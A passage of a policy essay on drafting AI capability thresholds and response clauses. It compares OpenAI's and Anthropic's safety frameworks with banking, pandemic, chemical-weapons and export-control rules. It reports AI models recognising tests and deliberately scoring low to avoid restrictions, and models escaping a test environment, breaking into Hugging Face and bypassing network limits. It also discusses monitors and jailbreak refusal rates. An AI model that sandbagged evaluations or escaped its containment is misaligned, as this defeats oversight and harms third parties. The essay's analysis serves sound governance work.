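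A drafter could have found the problem by applying the phases to earlier pandemics. The 1918 and 1968 pandemics would both have reached phase 6, although the first killed tens of millions of people and the second perhaps one to four million. In 2007 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had already published a five-category severity index based on the share of patients who die.

WHO had a reason to base its trigger on spread. Early death rates are unreliable because doctors see the sickest patients first and miss most mild cases, and waiting for good data on severity could have delayed the trigger until it was too late for vaccine production. H1N1 also killed roughly 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year, according to later estimates, many of them younger people. The declaration was correct under WHO's definition, and governments could reasonably have used it to start preparing.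 The mistake was to tie expensive commitments to a number that would be the same for a moderate pandemic and a catastrophic one.

An AI developer could make the same mistake with a benchmark that measures the range of a model's skills but not how much harm they could do. Drafters can check for this by listing several cases that would meet the trigger, from the mildest to the worst, and asking whether the response suits each one.

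### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a bank's capital ratio, an AI model's score can change because it is being measured. If the model detects that it is being tested, it may behave differently, and the score may then understate what the model can do in ordinary use.

Models have become fairly good at telling tests from real use. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that the best model they studied, given one record of each, would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent for people. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of conversations in one set of automated tests. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and newer models are probably better at recognising tests.

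A model can recognise a test without deliberately failing it. Much of the evidence on test recognition concerns conduct, where a model that suspects a test may act more carefully than usual. But models can also fail on purpose. In late 2024, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet arithmetic questions, along with documents indicating that its developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored high. Its accuracy fell from 99 percent to 34 percent. The situation was artificial, but a model could also learn from a published red line what will happen if it scores too well.

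Deliberate failure can lower a model's score enough to keep it below a threshold. Suppose the invented red line has a threshold of 20 out of 40 intrusion tasks. A model could complete 26, but it recognises 30 percent of the tasks as tests and deliberately fails those. It would complete about 18 and would not trigger the red line. Lowering the threshold to 18 would catch this model, but it would also catch models that can complete only 18 or 19 even when they try. And no one would know beforehand that 30 percent was the right allowance.

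Lowering the number is therefore a poor remedy. OpenAI's rule, which allows a cautious upper estimate when a model underperforms on purpose, helps only if somebody notices. A better check is to compare the score with a second record, as Askenazy and colleagues did with payrolls. If a company's own engineers use a model every day to find flaws that it fails to find in the test, the test result is wrong. The clause could say so:

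> The company must also restrict the model if its records of ordinary use show the model completing work at least as difficult as the tasks it failed in the test.

The clause is somewhat less precise because someone would have to judge what is "as difficult". It also requires access to the company's records, and it doesn't cover abilities that nobody has used yet.

### Visible failures and slow corrections

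The best defence of precise triggers is that people could see these failures and say what was wrong. Anyone could compare the A800's data rate of 400 with the limit of 600, and the bureau could then identify and remove the faulty condition. If the 2022 rule had forbidden exports of chips "significantly useful" for military AI, Nvidia might have been more cautious, or its lawyers might have argued that a slower A100 was a civilian product. Outsiders would have had trouble telling whether the rule was failing. Because the law on prompt corrective action named a ratio and the banks' ratios were on file, GAO could show that the action came too late.

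But a visible failure can go uncorrected for years. The chip rule took about a year to fix, and WHO's phases took four. GAO described the weakness of capital triggers in March 1991, and 32 years later regulators still hadn't added other triggers. The delays probably differed more because of who had to act than because of how obvious the flaws were. The bureau could amend its own rule, and it wanted the rule to be stricter. Adding a bank trigger required either several regulators to bind themselves to act sooner or Congress to make them.

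The damage done before a rule is corrected also varies. Deposit insurance losses are very large, but the fund can recover the money over time by charging banks. The H800s that Chinese companies bought before the change stayed in China, and DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after the bureau had closed that gap. If a dangerous AI model falls below a threshold and its developer publishes the weights, correcting the threshold afterwards won't remove the copies. For harms like that, the first failure does too much damage for learning from it to be the main plan. The drafter also needs a way to catch cases that the threshold misses, as catch-all clauses do in export control.

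Rules that can be corrected also need to be quick to correct. The invented red line requires 90 days' public notice before the Institute changes the number of tasks. If the Institute announced a cut from 20 tasks to 15, a company with a model that completes 17 could publish its weights during the notice period, much as the bureau feared buyers would stockpile equipment. The drafter could keep the 90 days for changes that loosen the line and let a stricter number apply immediately to all models with unpublished weights.

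## Attaching a response that will be carried out

Under the 1991 banking law, regulators at least knew what they had to do, and by when, once a bank's capital fell too low. AI companies' frameworks are often less definite. Anterola and colleagues report that METR examined twelve of them in 2025 and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight, so a third of the companies had not stated when they would stop building a model.

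### If-then commitments

Many company promises follow the if-then form of Karnofsky's tripwires, in which a developer commits to take precautions Y if a model can do X, and to delay if those precautions aren't ready. The main example in his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not deploy or keep the model.

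That last duty is awkward for a company that has just spent heavily on training, so Karnofsky expects developers to pause when they see warning signs. He suggests building in a buffer by starting the response once tests show that the capability is fairly near.

People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can accept the same if-then commitment. Those who expect it next year get precautions next year, and those who expect it never will pay for little more than some testing. But this only works if the response is as definite as the trigger. A response clause has to settle five things:

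- **The action.** "Pausing development" could mean stopping all training, or only new training runs, and it may or may not cover the company's own use of the model. In 2024 Google DeepMind promised to put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", which might mean only a more precise test.
- **The deadline.** Without one, a company can keep training while it discusses what to do.
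- **The person who orders it.** An engineer who sees the problem at midnight may have no authority to stop a run that costs millions of dollars.
- **The end.** A two-week pause ends after two weeks even if nobody has fixed anything. A pause that lasts until the safeguards are ready gives the company a reason to finish them, and also a reason to declare them finished.
- **The exceptions.** Some are sensible, such as letting safety tests continue. Others can cancel the promise.

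OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a response that settles most of this. OpenAI says automated monitors watch its most capable models during training and testing. If they detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof of a breach.

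The alert can take up to another 30 minutes, so an agent could have about an hour before anyone stops it. OpenAI has since built a control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the order to stop, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. People would therefore spend almost all of the hour noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

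OpenAI's response to dangerous hacking ability is much less definite. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two cybersecurity thresholds. The upper one mentions zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Find and build zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on such targets from a general goal |
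| What OpenAI must do | Meet its High security standard, guard against misuse before release, and guard against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal use | "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

The response to High is fairly detailed, with an appendix that gives pages of example safeguards and ways to test them. For Critical, the framework has no deadline, no list of activities that count as development, and no description of a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models yet and expected to update the framework before it had one.

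At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but management appoints its members and can decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The person who must order the halt is therefore also responsible for the revenue it would cost. That revenue includes sales of hacking tools to defenders, which the company regards as a critical source of income, according to Fortune (2026).

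It is also unclear how much staff capacity the process has. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, a conclusion it had come to the night before. The company paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

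Eleven days later, many Astra workloads were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI declared that the model met the Critical threshold and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The rollout began two days later.

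The evidence that Astra could exploit software flaws was strong. It scored 100 percent on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests with experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

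The wording would still have allowed OpenAI to argue that these results fall short of "many" critical systems, but the company didn't. That decision was probably easier than it looks, because a reputation for exceptional hacking ability also helps sell the product to defenders.

#### Whether the halt clause worked

Read narrowly, the clause never required OpenAI to halt anything. Astra did not officially reach Critical until 1 September, and by then OpenAI had decided that its safeguards were good enough. It had restarted its largest training run four days earlier.

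On a stricter reading, the duty began on 7 August. The framework calls for extra safeguards during development when OpenAI *forecasts* that a model will reach Critical, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the August slowdown as required by the framework. But the slowdown was not a halt, since some Astra training and testing met the new controls and continued throughout.

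OpenAI could answer that it had specified new controls by 7 August, so the duty to halt ended almost as soon as it began. The word "specified" weakens the clause, because a company can specify controls in an afternoon and take months to implement them. OpenAI did more than the clause required by keeping work paused until that work met the controls. Another company could adopt the same clause, list future safeguards and continue training the same day.

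OpenAI's original framework had a stricter condition. It allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after mitigation, as quoted in Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Astra's developers would have had to show that their precautions brought the model below Critical. OpenAI dropped this approach in 2025, saying that it was flawed to rerun capability tests on a model with its safeguards on. That objection is reasonable, at least for development, because a model that has learned to refuse may score low on the test even though a thief with its weights could train the refusals away.

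The clause therefore gave OpenAI a reason to test harder, warn the public and slow down, but it did not produce a halt. Outsiders can't check whether Astra's safeguards meet the Critical standard, because OpenAI does not appear to have published it.

#### OpenAI's account of the safeguards

OpenAI wanted to prevent both attacks by users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. In a set of tests that try to trick the model into helping with attacks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would still be weak protection against a patient attacker. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, the probability that at least one would get past Astra's refusals is 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including classifiers that block harmful exchanges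 and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

To test the models' own conduct, OpenAI gave each one very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, though a model that recognised the test would also leave the targets alone.

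The test copied a real incident. In July OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented this. But OpenAI was not running monitoring on the model that escaped. Constantin reports, from the chief scientist's account, that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A drafter should therefore specify both the safeguards and where they must operate.

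A small group of testers got access to Astra's full hacking abilities first, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI warned everyone else that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that had nothing to do with security. The company plans to reduce these false alarms.

### GPT-6.1 Terra

In October OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to developers. It costs $1 per million input tokens, half the price of GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI suggests using it for jobs such as copying invoices into accounting software. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold*, Terra keeps the protections built for Astra.

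This is consistent with the framework, which allows OpenAI to release a Critical model once its safeguards reduce the risk enough. It would also be odd to ban a cheap model for invoices if users couldn't get it to attack anyone. But wider access makes it harder for safeguards to reduce the risk enough. Anterola and colleagues include this in their risk model by multiplying expected harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for a public service, lower for restricted access and possibly higher when anyone can download the weights.

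To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack and that the safeguards stop 99 out of 100 attackers.

| | 1,000 testers | 10 million subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attackers | 0.01 | 100 |
| Expected attackers who succeed | 0.0001 | 1 |

For the public release to be as safe as the test, the safeguards would have to stop all but one attacker in a million. Vetting the testers would widen the gap in risk between the test and the release, since vetted testers are less likely than strangers to be criminals. A response clause could therefore require stronger evidence for the safeguards as access widens, instead of accepting the same safeguards for every later product.

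The framework also has no cyber threshold above Critical, so a model ten times as capable as Terra would not cross another one. OpenAI would still have to judge whether its safeguards were sufficient, but no written trigger would require it to stop and reassess.

### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Two models from April show how much a written threshold changed in practice. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, added the safeguards for that level and released it to the public. Anthropic had no cyber threshold by then. It announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. That description sounds much like OpenAI's wording for its Critical level.

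Anthropic nevertheless kept Mythos Preview from general release. It gave the model to a few dozen organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The company said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction.

The UK AI Security Institute tested both models on a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. The counts depend on the version of the model:

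| Model and version | Evaluator | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | UK AI Security Institute | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version (May) | UK AI Security Institute | 6 of 10 |

The one-attempt difference in April is no evidence that either model was better. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and Anterola and colleagues caution that the test does not directly estimate success in real crime.

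So Anthropic, which had no threshold, restricted its model more tightly than OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5, though the two models did about equally well in this test. OpenAI's threshold was still useful because customers and rivals could read in advance what High would mean for GPT-5.5. Nobody could have predicted Anthropic's decision from its policy, and Anthropic could have reversed it the next day without breaking any promise.

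### Exceptions and withdrawn pledges

#### When a competitor goes first

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

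OpenAI argues that another developer's reckless release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own precautions can achieve. This is a fair argument when both models have the same dangerous ability. If criminals can already download a model that writes zero-day exploits, heavy restrictions on Astra protect few people and mostly burden defenders.

The last condition prevents two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other indefinitely. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 90 on some scale and a rival releases a model with safeguards rated 60. OpenAI may go down to 61, but the rival can't use the clause to go below 60, because it would be less protective than OpenAI. Still, every company with the clause may lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

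When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already create. A competitor's conduct can therefore lower the standard without OpenAI invoking the formal exception clause or having to announce anything. *Path to Astra* does not mention the clause and bases its case for release on the safeguards themselves.

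#### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In version 3, released in February 2026, the company limited that promise to cases where it has a significant lead over its competitors.

Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic describing safety as "a collective action problem" because the overall risk depends on several developers. The company argued that if the careful developers stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That could well be true of a long pause by one company among several equals. Barrett and Dannenberg's players faced a similar problem, since a contribution that cannot avert the catastrophe alone is mostly wasted.

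But the new condition fails when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. If three companies are within a month of each other, none has a significant lead, so this kind of promise would stop none of them. A pledge to pause if the others do would have kept some of the old promise's value, because each company could then help get the others to pause.

Version 3 also dropped cybersecurity as a category, six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Version 2.2 had described sophisticated, destructive attacks as a possible serious risk but set no threshold, on the grounds that neither the right threshold nor the safeguards were clear yet. Anterola and colleagues observe that Anthropic removed the category without settling either question, and that it still tests for cyber ability but has no commitment to act on the results.

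#### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. It appears not to have published a new version by early December, and Help Net Security's account of Terra still relied on the April 2025 text.

OpenAI has published other documents that could be mistaken for the promised rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. Its Frontier Governance Framework, issued in May, explains how its practices fit the laws of California and the EU. It came three months before OpenAI promised the rewrite, and the company described the Preparedness Framework as still its foundation. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and commits OpenAI to training frontier models without live internet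 access. These changes are real, and perhaps better than a hurried rewrite, but they leave the halt clause unchanged. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before reaching Critical, but it has now released two Critical models under the old version.

#### A tighter response clause

A drafter could close most of these gaps in a paragraph:

> If the Evaluator finds that a model meets the threshold, or cannot rule this out, the company must within 24 hours stop training the model and any successor built from it, and limit its use to the safety tests in Annex C. Work may resume when the Evaluator has tested the safeguards in Annex D and confirmed in writing that they meet the standard stated there. The company must show separately that the safeguards are sufficient for each wider group of users. A competitor's conduct does not change these duties unless the regulator lowers the standard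 for all companies and publishes its reasons.

This clause would have stopped all of Astra's training in August, including the work that already met OpenAI's stricter controls. The company would reasonably object if the Evaluator took three months to reply, so the clause should also give the Evaluator a deadline. The exception for safety tests matters because halting safety and alignment work, which OpenAI moved to the new secure systems first, would delay the safeguards needed to lift the halt. But the exempt tests have to be listed, or a company could call almost any training run alignment research.

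### What caused the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work or held back models several times in 2026, usually without a written trigger. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI immediately paused its frontier models in research systems where they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's post of 18 August attributes the slowdown to both the break-in and the suspicion that Astra was Critical, while *Path to Astra* links the two-week pause to the break-in.

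On 20 September a model in training bypassed OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company later acknowledged the pause had hurt its competitive position.

Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for describing its work to users. Jain also described a trade-off between a model that stops at every obstacle, which is lazy, and one that never stops, which may exceed its instructions. InfoCom reported that Anthropic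 delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any incident.

| When | What the company stopped or held back | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: general release of Mythos Preview | Discretion |
| July | OpenAI: frontier models with code or internet tools in research systems | Incident |
| July to August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models | Incident, with the Critical threshold as a possible second cause |
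| 7 August | OpenAI: Astra work that failed stricter controls | Written trigger |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest reinforcement-learning run | Incident and written trigger |
| From 20 September | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models, for 11 days | Incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Discretion |
| Autumn | Anthropic: pretraining of new frontier models, for six weeks | Discretion |

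A written trigger was the main cause of one of the eight stops and contributed to one or two others. The September stop, probably the broadest, followed an incident.

The table understates the effect of written triggers. When OpenAI prepared its High safeguards in time, it did not need to pause, so the table does not record that success. The explanations also come from the companies themselves, which might prefer to present a forced stop as a free choice. The eight cases come from two companies in a year of intense public attention, so they are a poor guide to how either would behave in a quieter year with a rival just ahead.

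The companies' written commitments don't match what made them stop. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for what a model can do, but the incidents in July and September, and the flaw in GPT-6.1 Astra, concerned what models did without permission. The framework lists some misconduct, such as undermining safeguards, as a subject for research, but sets no threshold for it that would stop a training run.

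Unauthorised access is fairly easy to write into a trigger. A clause could require a company to stop a training run within an hour of learning that a model had reached any outside computer without permission, and to keep it stopped until an outside evaluator had confirmed the repair. OpenAI did roughly the first half of this in September without such a clause. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes its research and safety vice president, Amelia Glaese, on how long paused work would have to wait in August: "As long as it takes to get there". A written clause would commit the company to waiting that long the next time, even if a competitor was about to release a better model.

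## Combining a precise trigger with a broad duty

A clause on unauthorised access would not cover a model that causes harm without leaving the company's own network. Every precise trigger has such gaps, and lawmakers in other fields have often covered them with a broader duty in the same text. The precise trigger settles most cases without argument, leaving the broad duty to cover dangerous cases that the drafters didn't foresee.

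### Chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the type and amount fit that purpose. The convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals by acting on living processes.

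The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what countries must declare and what inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check. The strictest list includes sarin and mustard gas, and a country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on it. The schedules don't define what is banned. Chlorine is on none of them because it is widely used to clean water, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. In January 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

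The Novichok nerve agents tested this design. Soviet chemists developed them in secret, and one of those chemists published the agents' structures in 2008. They were still not on any of the convention's lists in March 2018, when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. The attack still clearly breached the convention, because putting nerve agent on a door handle could serve no permitted purpose. The convention's members added the Novichoks to the strictest list in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

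Listing Novichoks mattered because it changed what countries had to declare. Before, a country had to declare a factory making an unlisted chemical that contained phosphorus or fluorine, as Novichoks do, only if the factory made more than 30 tonnes a year, even though a few milligrams of a Novichok can kill. Afterwards, it had to declare any facility that made the listed agents, however small, except laboratories making tiny amounts for research or medicine.

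Two months later the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. The OPCW found a nerve agent that was not on the list but was closely related to agents that were. The general ban covered it too.

So the ban stopped attackers from escaping the law by using a new molecule, as its drafters intended, but it didn't prevent any of these attacks. The convention's greatest success, the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons by July 2023, depended on declarations and inspectors. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which would help enforce the general ban, but by 2025 none had done so. Accusing another government is politically risky, so a power that depends on an accusation may go unused.

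A ban based on purpose would also work less well for AI than for chemical weapons. A government that makes nerve agent for an attack knows what it is doing, whereas OpenAI did not want its models to break into Hugging Face. A broad duty for AI should depend on what the system does or could do, regardless of anyone's intentions.

### The EU's presumption

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk unless its developer can show that, exceptionally, the model's characteristics mean it does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

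The threshold therefore decides who has to produce the evidence. The developer has to if its model is above the threshold, which is sensible because the developer has the model. Otherwise the Commission has to make the case, using criteria that include benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. One criterion adds another presumption, that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. A designated developer can ask for reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

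Designation could cover a model like DeepSeek-V3, which is below the threshold despite its strong benchmark results. But DeepSeek published V3's weights, and designation would not retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. Designation works best for a model the developer still controls, or to bind the developer before it releases the next version.

By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public record of the Commission designating a model below the threshold or accepting a developer's rebuttal above it. One reason may be that its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August. Another is that large developers have little to gain from a rebuttal when they already do much of the required testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, applies the company's process for assessing systemic risks to covered models it releases and to some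 it uses internally. The design looks sound, but nobody yet knows how much evidence the Commission would need to designate a model against its developer's wishes.

### Export controls on unlisted goods

Export controls start with lists of goods, like the chip thresholds described earlier. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had built much of its weapons programme with imported equipment, some of it too ordinary to be on any list. Many governments now add a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods that may be meant for a dangerous use.

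Under the EU's version, an exporter needs a licence once its government tells it that the goods may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that already knows this must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence. The US rules go slightly further by treating awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to ask what a customer wants.

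The US government has used such letters for AI chips. In August 2022 it told Nvidia that the A100 and H100 needed licences for export to China, six weeks before it published the rule that set numerical thresholds. In its April 2025 letter about the H20, it cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

This is a fairly good record for a catch-all. Officials could act within days, and in 2022 they soon turned the letter into a general rule. But Nvidia had been selling the H20 for about a year before the second letter came, and it then took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. A letter also binds only the company that receives it, and competitors may not learn why that company got one.

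For an AI red line, the most useful part of this design is the exporter's duty to speak up. A regulator can't watch every training run, but the company's engineers can, and a drafter can require the company to report a danger that the trigger doesn't cover. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework contained the beginnings of such a duty. Besides tracking its listed risks, OpenAI promised to keep searching for "unknown-unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had identified yet. The drafter of a backstop clause needs to go beyond a promise to search and specify whom the company must tell and what happens next.

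### Changing the line

A catch-all gives officials time to update the list, but somebody must have the power to do it. The routes differ a great deal in speed and in who can object:

| Route | Example | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | California's technology department must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them | A full vote, which may never happen |
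| Delegated act | The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold | Parliament or the Council can block it within three months, which either can extend to six |
| Treaty members | Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on a listed chemical for every member | Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that countries must ratify |
| The company | OpenAI and Anthropic revise their own safety frameworks | Mostly criticism |

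In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks on OpenAI's behalf for national rules that can evolve with the technology. This is a reasonable request, since a benchmark can become useless within a year and Congress left the capital triggers for banks unchanged for decades. Under the Montreal Protocol, member countries can change the numbers quickly by vote, but changes of scope require ratification. The same division would suit an AI treaty, where governments could agree once on the red line's purpose and let specialists adjust the tests.

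Those specialists need an institution to work in. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the existing network of national AI institutes to help develop technical standards. Governments could adopt or ignore these standards, which OpenAI does not intend as a licensing system. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027. That body could probably update a test faster than any government, but the companies founding it would also gain the most from an easier test.

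#### How a line drifts

A body that can easily repair a red line can also weaken it. Suppose the body may change the pass mark in a test of 30 research projects, and the mark starts at 15. Every six months the best models come close to the mark, nothing terrible has happened, and the body raises it by one. After three years the mark is 21, which nobody ever proposed, though each step looked reasonable compared with the one before it.

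Notice of a change to the number gives outsiders time to object. Publishing the reasons for the change helps more, especially if the text also states the line's purpose, because a court can then ask whether the new number still serves that purpose. Without a stated purpose, critics can only compare the new number with the old one.

The strictest protection allows changes in only one direction. US law forbids the Energy Department from weakening an efficiency standard it has set for household appliances. In January 2001 the department required new central air conditioners to reach a rating of 13. The next administration tried to lower the required rating to 12, but a federal appeals court blocked the change in 2004.

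The same rule could do harm in AI. If officials had banned anything more capable than GPT-2 in 2019, the rule would have made that ban permanent. Officials who know they can never loosen a strict number may also choose a lax one at first. It is probably better to make loosening slow and difficult than impossible, while letting stricter numbers take effect at once. Immediate changes will give some companies nasty surprises, as happened to Nvidia, so officials should have to explain why they tightened a number.

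### Safety cases: no threshold at all

Some industries require a company to show that its system is safe before proceeding, instead of setting a threshold that would need updating. The company does this in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a report that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will operate.

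The argument usually divides a large claim into smaller, testable ones. For example, the claim that a training run is safe might depend on the claim that the model can't reach the internet, which in turn depends on the results of attempts to break out. Anthropic wrote in its sketches of such arguments for AI that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages and should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

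#### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes this approach for reinforcement learning. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

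卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the procedure:

1. The training team explains in writing how it will keep the model aligned, contained and monitored.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
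4. Internal overseers can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is true.
5. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company immediately starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

OpenAI said it was already applying the guidelines. It had acted similarly in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

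Every frontier run needs a case, whatever the model's capability score, so a team can't avoid the duty because its model scored 14 instead of 15. The team also has to address dangers that no legislator listed. The burden of proof falls on the people who have the evidence, which the earlier comparison of the two burdens supports when safeguards cost little compared with the danger.

The procedure still uses precise triggers. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, with specific thresholds that block a run. It also notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment. OpenAI has a separate safety review for that, though in November it wrote only that its Safety Advisory Group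 "may" review the decisions.

#### Who has to be persuaded

The three leaders with a veto in this procedure all work for OpenAI and read the same document, so they will probably make some of the same mistakes. If each had a 30 percent chance of missing a fatal flaw, all three would miss it less than 3 percent of the time if their mistakes were independent, and 30 percent of the time if their mistakes were always the same. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between. thezvi would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management.

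After an explosion and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, Britain required offshore operators by law to have a safety case accepted by the government's safety regulator before they could run a platform.

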